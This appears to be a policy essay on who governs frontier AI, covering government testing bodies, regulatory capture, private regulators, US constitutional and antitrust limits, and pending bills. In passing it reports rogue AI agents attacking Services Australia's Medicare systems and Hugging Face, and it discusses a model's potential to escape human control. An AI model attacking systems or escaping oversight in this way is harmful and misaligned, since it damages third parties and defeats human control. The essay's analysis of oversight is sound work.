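Even well-paid experts cannot study records they are not allowed to see. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares AI with older technologies. Researchers can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it using published science. Patents also require inventors to disclose how their inventions work. Frontier developers rely on trade secrets and confidentiality agreements instead, so governments know little about how frontier models are built beyond what the developers choose to disclose.

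This explanation fits incident reports and usage statistics well. Australia, for example, could not have learned from its own servers why OpenAI's agent attacked them. Access to a model can matter as much as access to records, and IFP reports that CISA, the US cyber agency, still did not have Claude Mythos weeks after its release.

But governments can require developers to share the information with them. In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a compulsory register of frontier models. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data it had used, what tests it had run and what dangers it knew of. The model would not have to pass any test. Businesses could buy only registered models, so the government could quickly stop sales of a model by suspending its registration. Hadfield points out that the United States registers cars, pesticides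 and medical devices but has no register for AI models.

Control of information also explains little about why developers write standards. To publish MCP, its format for connecting models to outside tools, Anthropic needed a working design that other companies wanted to use, not secret records.

### Governments that stop, and governments that ask

CAISI is the clearest case of a government giving up work it already knew how to do. By late June 2026 there were reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised these reports with two White House officials. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) confirmed that publication had stopped. A bigger budget would not have made the findings public, and the public now depends more on the developers' own system cards.

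The White House has also taken more control of CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

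Governments sometimes ask developers for help directly. The US Labor Department asked for their data on jobs, and the White House told three of them to agree on standards after its own plan for a regulator stalled. Britain has also accepted help from OpenAI and Anthropic, which will provide up to £200 million in model credits for a government biosecurity initiative, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is more than three times UK AISI's planned annual budget. The government still runs the initiative, but switching suppliers may become harder once its scientists have built their work around these models.

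Government invitations explain only part of this shift, because developers also start projects that no government requested. Anthropic launched both MCP and its Economic Index on its own initiative.

### What developers gain

Commercial gain explains some of those projects. A common format for tools makes Claude more useful to businesses, and a chatbot that answers questions about voting is more useful to its owner's customers than one that refuses. Companies could therefore take on some of an election office's work without setting out to do so. Google's study of AI at work also fits this explanation, since it left out most of the business products that employers might use to replace staff.

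Almost any behaviour can look commercially motivated. A company that opposes regulation saves money, while one that supports it may hope to burden its rivals. Experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for a study of industry influence disagreed about why companies ask for rules. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another suspected that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors must bear the same costs.

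Choices that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, and Anthropic has asked for a lower legal threshold that would probably affect it more than most developers. Profit is therefore a better explanation of which functions developers take up, and what they leave out, than of every decision they make. It also doesn't explain why no public body was already doing the work.

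### Telling capture from advice

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence is not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company proposed.

In January and February 2024, the lead researcher conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researcher showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy, invited them to add others and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the six most common answers.

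| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| **Advocacy** | 13 | Lobby through meetings, dinners and briefings |
| **Academic capture** | 10 | Fund research or supply the computing power it needs |
| **Information management** | 9 | Withhold information or release it selectively |
| **Status** | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to engineers and famous executives |
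| **Media capture** | 7 | Pay for content, co-host events and build ties with journalists |

Some interviewees worried that voluntary commitments and company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the agenda for regulation. They were right about the influence, because California, New York and the EU later built rules around such policies. But under Wei and colleagues' definition, those rules are captured only if they are worse for the public than the alternatives, which the influence alone doesn't show.

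Most interviewees did not think US policy was captured in early 2024. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger David Sacks sees in Anthropic's draft bill.

The counts show in how many interviews people treated a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list may have prompted some of their answers. Excluding current employees of developers avoided one bias but left out people who know what the companies do. The study covered only harmful influence and took place before any of the state laws on frontier AI existed. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they may have disagreed about which policies went against the public interest.

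Khan offers a more practical way to keep technical advice from becoming capture. The public body should publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say over the text. The EU's quality management standard for AI does fairly well on these criteria, since the Commission could reject the text large technology companies preferred and the public could comment on the draft. The White House framework for reviewing models fails the publication requirement because it is secret, and that is enough for it to fall short.

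A public body without these protections can be worse than having no public body. Khan warns that an official evaluator using methods the industry has shaped would give companies' preferences the credibility of a government judgement.

### Why Britain, Australia and the United States differ

The table shows that the governments with the most experts do not have the most control over developers, so capacity alone does not decide who does this work.

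| | Technical capacity | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | CAISI receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head | No standing power to demand or block a model |
| **Britain** | UK AISI has over 100 technical staff | None; testing depends on developers' consent |
| **European Union** | The AI Office has over 125 staff of all kinds and 60 outside scientific advisers | Can demand documents, evaluate models, fine providers and order recalls |
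| **Australia** | The government announced its AI Safety Institute only in November 2025 | A regulator and compulsory duties announced, but not yet law |

Australia is the most telling case because it chose regulation before it had built much expertise. On 10 November 2026 the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, which Piper Alderman sets out. They would have to:

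- keep their models secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Each duty matches a recommendation that a parliamentary committee sent to the prime minister on 12 October, less than three weeks after the public learned of the Medicare breach. The breach gave politicians a strong reason to act but did not increase the number of engineers in Australia.

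Australia has so far only announced that it intends to regulate, without a draft law, a start date or a definition of the companies the rules would cover. If the regulator cannot hire enough specialists, it may have to accept developers' explanations of their own tests, even if it has the legal power to challenge them.

Britain has the opposite problem. In its October budget, the government promised £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit can hire investigators with this money, but funding alone doesn't give it the power to make a developer hand over its logs.

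The US government is richer than the other two and has most of the leading developers within its jurisdiction, so it could more easily build capacity and legal power. It has left standards largely to the companies because of political choices, including the disagreements that stalled its own plan. It also has more to gain from the industry's growth, whereas Australia suffered a breach by a company whose profits mostly go elsewhere. Comparing a few governments cannot show how much each cause matters. But CAISI's small budget is itself a political choice, so it does little to explain the government's other choices.

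### Buying expertise from someone else

Governments that cannot hire enough experts may not have to rely on developers. Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, in which developers would have to hire licensed private regulators and the government would check the results against its own targets.

Suppose the target is that at most 1 in 10,000 attempts to get a model's help with a biological weapon succeed. One private regulator might attack the model every day with automated prompts, while another might employ biologists to look for weaknesses and inspect the developer's logs. Government testers would repeat the attacks on a sample of approved models. If models approved by the first regulator failed more often, that regulator would have to improve its methods or lose its licence. Both regulators could pay market salaries without waiting for Congress to change federal pay.

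Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version in which developers that accept oversight by an authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and wants several private bodies to try different approaches. He would also regulate companies rather than individual models, partly because developers can update a model almost every week. The voluntary design should meet less resistance from the industry, but a developer with poor safeguards could stay out and accept the risk of being sued.

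Both proposals deal with the shortage of experts better than with the other causes. A private regulator would still need a legal right to see developers' records, which Hadfield's register could partly supply. It would also have very few customers, so it might be tempted to be lenient with them, as an auditor might, and the government would need enough experts of its own to notice. The target also has to be measurable. A tester can count successful attacks on a biological safeguard, but Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure a model's potential to escape human control.

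Khan also questions whether the government needs private assessors at all. Such assessors are useful when officials have too many products to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. A government team might be quicker to set up and would not depend on the companies for business. If the six companies in the White House accord split equally the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs, each would pay $14 million a year. Congress could collect that as a compulsory levy, which would let CAISI hire more people without letting any company choose its examiner.

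## Who can hold developers to account for public functions

More money for CAISI would buy expertise and put more of the work under public law, which binds government agencies much more tightly than companies. US agencies can use only the powers Congress has given them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and consider comments on them, and people harmed by an agency's final decision can challenge it in court. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request agency records.

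| Duty | How it binds a US agency | How far it reaches a developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal mandate** | The agency needs a power granted by law | A company may do whatever the law does not forbid |
| **Public consultation** | The agency must publish most proposed rules and consider comments | Generally none |
| **Reasons** | A court can strike down a decision the agency has not properly explained | California requires reasons for material changes to a safety framework, but nobody has to judge them |
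| **Access to records** | Anyone can request them, with exceptions | Outsiders need a regulator, court or legislature to obtain them |
| **Appeal to courts** | People harmed by a final decision can challenge it | People need an ordinary claim, such as negligence or breach of contract |
| **Legislative oversight** | Congress sets the budget and can question officials | Congress can demand documents and testimony but does not set the budget |

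Legislators are best placed to oversee developers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A hearing can embarrass a chief executive and uncover documents, but it can't reverse a decision to release a model.

Agencies escape some of these duties too. An agency that only gives advice usually doesn't have to consult the public first. Officials have kept secret the White House framework for reviewing models. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, so a developer's test results can stay hidden after CAISI receives them.

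A company doesn't take on a public body's legal duties just by doing public work. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that performing a function binds a private body to the Constitution only if governments have traditionally and exclusively performed that function. Private firms have tested products for more than a century, so a developer's tests would not qualify. English courts are somewhat more flexible. In *Datafin* (1987), they agreed to review decisions of the Takeover Panel, a private body that policed company takeovers without statutory powers, because the government relied on it. They might treat an industry standards body for AI the same way, but probably not a developer testing its own model.

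### Promises, lawsuits and shareholders

Without public-law duties, people have to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as consumer protection law, which works best when a company has made a specific promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the White House accord could be enforced this way because the companies made their commitments in public. The case would be simple if a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor. But the accord also asks for "robust" internal controls, and Cato points out that no agency or document defines that term. A new developer that never signed the accord could not be held to it this way, because it would have made no promise.

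The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order.

Anthropic's August risk report is a harder case, because its public wording was accurate but understated how much the company's research was speeding up. A literally true statement can be deceptive if it leaves a false impression. But the FTC would have to show that the impression mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot based on how fast its developer does research.

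Investors might care much more. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. In a filing for that sale, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. Shareholders can sue over false or misleading statements that matter to the investment, but a danger that falls mainly on outsiders may not affect the share price. Shareholders also often can't sue over silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the main anti-fraud rule against a pure omission, meaning one that doesn't make another statement misleading.

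Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, they must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's opening valuation, 2% would cost $26 billion, so the threshold is $2 million. A pension fund could afford that, but the requirement excludes almost everyone a model might harm.

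A board can act much faster than a court if its members are willing and the company's staff and investors accept the decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most employees threatened to leave.

Lawsuits over harm are useful because a court can make a developer hand over internal records. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, note that the law already requires reasonable care and that people are suing developers over self-harm involving chatbots. But a plaintiff needs an injury the law recognises. If a chatbot gives 10,000 people the wrong date for an election, none of them has an obvious financial loss to recover. If legislators cut a training scheme because of a misleading statistic, the workers who miss out would struggle to sue the company that published the statistic.

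Very large harms cause the opposite problem. Victims of an epidemic would have strong claims, but no developer could pay them all. In the regulatory blueprint Khan examines, liability for severe harm is supposed to give every other obligation its force. Khan objects that the blueprint states this liability as a single principle and leaves the workable legal standard to others.

Contracts can prevent harm instead of compensating for it afterwards. A hospital buying an AI service can insist on seeing test results, inspecting the safeguards and hearing about incidents within a day. But someone who isn't a party to the contract usually can't enforce it. Services Australia was the target of OpenAI's agent, not its user, so a well-written customer contract would not have led to an earlier warning.

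All these methods work better when employees can speak. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Tam describes Connecticut's law as narrower, focused on internal reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients, so it would probably not have covered the conversations at issue in Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI. Legislators could add government-approved evaluators to the list.

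### How much power Congress can give a private body

An industry body with legal force would fill some of these gaps, but the US Constitution limits how far private people can exercise public power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. The Court objected especially to giving such power to people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they regulated. Four years later, it accepted a revised scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

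Courts still look for that kind of control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered fees that telecoms companies pay to subsidise phone and internet service. A private non-profit prepares the financial estimates used to set the fees. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three, partly because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes the final decision and the non-profit only assists it.

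Litigation over horse racing shows that the details of government supervision can decide whether a private regulator is constitutional. A 2020 law put a private authority, supervised by the FTC, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety. At first the FTC could reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the law, and a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the arrangement down in November 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change the authority's rules. The same court then accepted the rule-making but ruled in 2024 that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. Two other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

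FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers, tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, in a fast-track proceeding. The expulsion could have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and the firm might have closed by the time of the review. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington found that expelling the firm before SEC review was probably unconstitutional, but let the proceeding continue as long as any expulsion waited for that review. According to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy, FINRA changed its rules and a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026.

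These cases suggest a fairly clear design for AI. An industry body could write tests, run them and recommend that a model come off the market. A government official would need the power to rewrite the tests and would have to review any suspension before it took effect. To allow a quick response in an emergency, Congress could let the official issue a temporary order the same day on the body's advice.

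The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, thinks even a FINRA-like regulator would fail. In August, its lawyer Morgan (2026) argued in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires the president to appoint federal officers with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint less senior ones. Morgan says FINRA's officials enforce federal law but are not appointed in any of these ways.

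The argument is serious, but current law doesn't support the conclusion that there "can't be" a FINRA for AI. The appeals court in *Alpine* did not decide the Appointments Clause question. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court contrasted private self-regulatory bodies with a board that Congress created and whose members the SEC appointed. The Court has become more protective of presidential control since then and might one day agree with Morgan.

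Congress could also avoid the problem by copying the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The board is legally a non-profit corporation funded by compulsory fees on companies and brokers, and it has paid salaries far above the federal scale. In 2010 the Supreme Court made its members easier to remove but let the board continue. The Commerce Secretary could appoint the members of an AI version, which would answer Morgan's main objection and still let the body compete for engineers. Developers would lose their seats, which is arguably another advantage.

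SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would avoid the constitutional question because its members would agree to its rules voluntarily and the government would give it no power. But it could punish a member only as the agreement allowed, and a developer that left could keep selling its models. Hoefer calls compulsory membership the "constitutional hinge" and notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983. If Congress made SAFA's approval a condition of selling a model, SAFA would need a government supervisor with real control over its decisions.

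### Agreements between rivals

A voluntary body also faces an antitrust risk that a compulsory one largely avoids, because companies that agree on a rule among themselves, rather than obeying a law, may be conspiring with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including bare agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

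Shared safety tests would normally get the more lenient treatment, although standards can be abused. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at a maker of boiler safety devices sat on a standards committee. The company used its influence to get a letter suggesting that a competitor's new device was unsafe, and its sales staff showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the standards society itself liable. SAFA could face similar claims if a founder's employees helped to fail a smaller rival's model.

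Agreements on the pace of development are riskier. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares three ways of stopping work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each developer decides alone, there is little legal risk, but competitors may carry on. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still looks coordinated. A formal agreement among the developers would be the most reliable but carry the most legal risk, since notifying rivals, checking that they have stopped and punishing those that haven't would all help prove that the developers restricted output.

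A court might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on the public. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the proven loss. State attorneys general could also sue, regardless of what the federal government had decided.

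In September, Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, warned that asking for an exemption while lobbying for new rules could look like "moat digging", Fladgate reports. Companies already at the frontier could use their agreement to keep others out. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, particularly about agreements on the pace of development, since a leading developer gains if its closest rival has to slow down.

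An antitrust waiver could permit useful cooperation between developers while still prohibiting the dangerous kind. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points to a 2015 law that already lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Congress could extend that law to information about rogue agents and failed safeguards without letting companies agree on release dates. Felstead also proposes amending another statute to permit temporary, reviewable limits on output that are tied to a specific danger. The FTC and the Justice Department could also publish guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them.

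A statute is the better way to control pace. If Congress required every developer to stop at a certain threshold, the companies would not need to reach an agreement with one another, and the decision would come from people whom voters can remove. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

### Effects on legislators, agencies and other governments

Voluntary measures may reduce the pressure for such laws. Hadfield and Freedman argue that self-regulation can create "the appearance of accountability without its substance". Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers and so has an interest in this criticism, but independent evidence supports the criticism. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government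 officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

American opinion on AI has not followed that pattern so far. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In September a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Six companies signed the White House accord two weeks later, and legislators then proposed stricter bills than before. Demand for regulation might have been even higher without the accord, but the summer's rogue agents probably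 influenced it far more than any voluntary promise did.

Political opposition better explains why some laws have not passed. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that a state bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

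There is less evidence that agencies lose expertise because developers do the work. The strongest example is the FAA, which came to depend on Boeing for much of what it knew about the 737 MAX. With AI, most governments never had the expertise to lose. Britain built its expertise while developers were testing their own models, and CAISI's troubles come more from politics and pay. The risk is that agencies stop learning, because an official who reads a private verifier's report every month gets less practice at finding faults than one who runs the tests. Some tests also need people with access to secrets. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory reviews involving the National Security Agency, thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews.

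Independent critics can also fall silent. In November Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, signed a statement attacking Anthropic's safety record. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, he wrote that several AI safety groups privately agreed with it but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. Nobody can check this claim without knowing which groups he meant, and Hendrycks has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI. But the incentive is plausible, because many groups that evaluate developers also need access to the developers' models.

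The immediate problem for smaller and open-model developers is that others write the rules. Cato complains that they had no part in drafting the accord, though it may become the standard that courts expect everyone to meet. Nobody has yet measured the effect on competition in AI, but the EU's data protection law offers a partial comparison. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after it took effect in 2018, and that the market became more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. These changes had faded by the end of the year. That was a public law, so government control doesn't by itself protect small firms. Size thresholds help more, provided the largest companies don't set them.

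Governments abroad want checks of their own. Fladgate reports that the British government came under more pressure to give UK AISI a basis in law after Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release. A parliamentary committee on human rights had already called for this. In her annual address, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to work with Britain and Canada on evaluating models. These governments may distrust the companies, but American allies also have reason to worry about depending on Washington, because the Trump administration had blocked British testers from American models for a time.

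### Three bills that would divide the work differently

Three proposals in Congress would move some of these functions to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

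| | FRONTIER, as revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety standards** | No binding federal standards | Models need federal approval | Government sets them |
| **Testing** | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Stopping a release** | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a model |
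| **Stronger state laws** | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| **Party support** | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

FRONTIER would change the developers' role least. Under the July version, they would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell an under secretary of commerce about critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The under secretary would also license the private verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that despite these duties, only a single line in the definitions created the position. The July version would also have barred states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting duties, but Trahan has since reversed that,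 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

MONITOR keeps private verifiers but makes the government responsible for the result, because a model could not go on sale without official approval. This fits the constitutional cases well, since private experts would do the tests and a public official would decide. Much would still depend on who chose and paid the verifiers.

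SAFE AI would take the most work back from developers. Government staff would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, so officials would build their own expertise. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could have given the Australian government a clearer claim over the Medicare breach. CAISI could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow and a minimum level of human oversight in AI research. Developers would then limit their pace under a legal order instead of an agreement with rivals.

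It would also require the most work from an agency that is already short of money and specialists. Khan warns that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. If the government had to approve every model but could properly test only half, it would have to delay the rest or approve them without proper testing.

None of the three does much for public statistics. FRONTIER grew out of a draft that had a section on how AI affects jobs, but *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July bill as only that draft's "frontier-oversight core". A narrow definition can also exclude the incidents a bill should cover, as in the rival AI Kill Switch Act. That bill would let the Homeland Security Department shut down dangerous systems, and its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But it covers only systems that companies offer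 to others and incidents outside structured testing, and according to Broadband Breakfast, the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model.

SAFE AI's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. At the recent pace, a developer would release around five major models in that time. The bill also has to pass. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and they won't have the two-thirds majority in either house to override a veto by President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers haven't agreed on which core ideas to include or whether federal rules should override state ones.

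California may move first. Random Lengths News reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, the bill on private verifiers that AI Frontiers had reported as failing, and a law that creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The recommendations Newsom released in November would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on them with the legislature from January.
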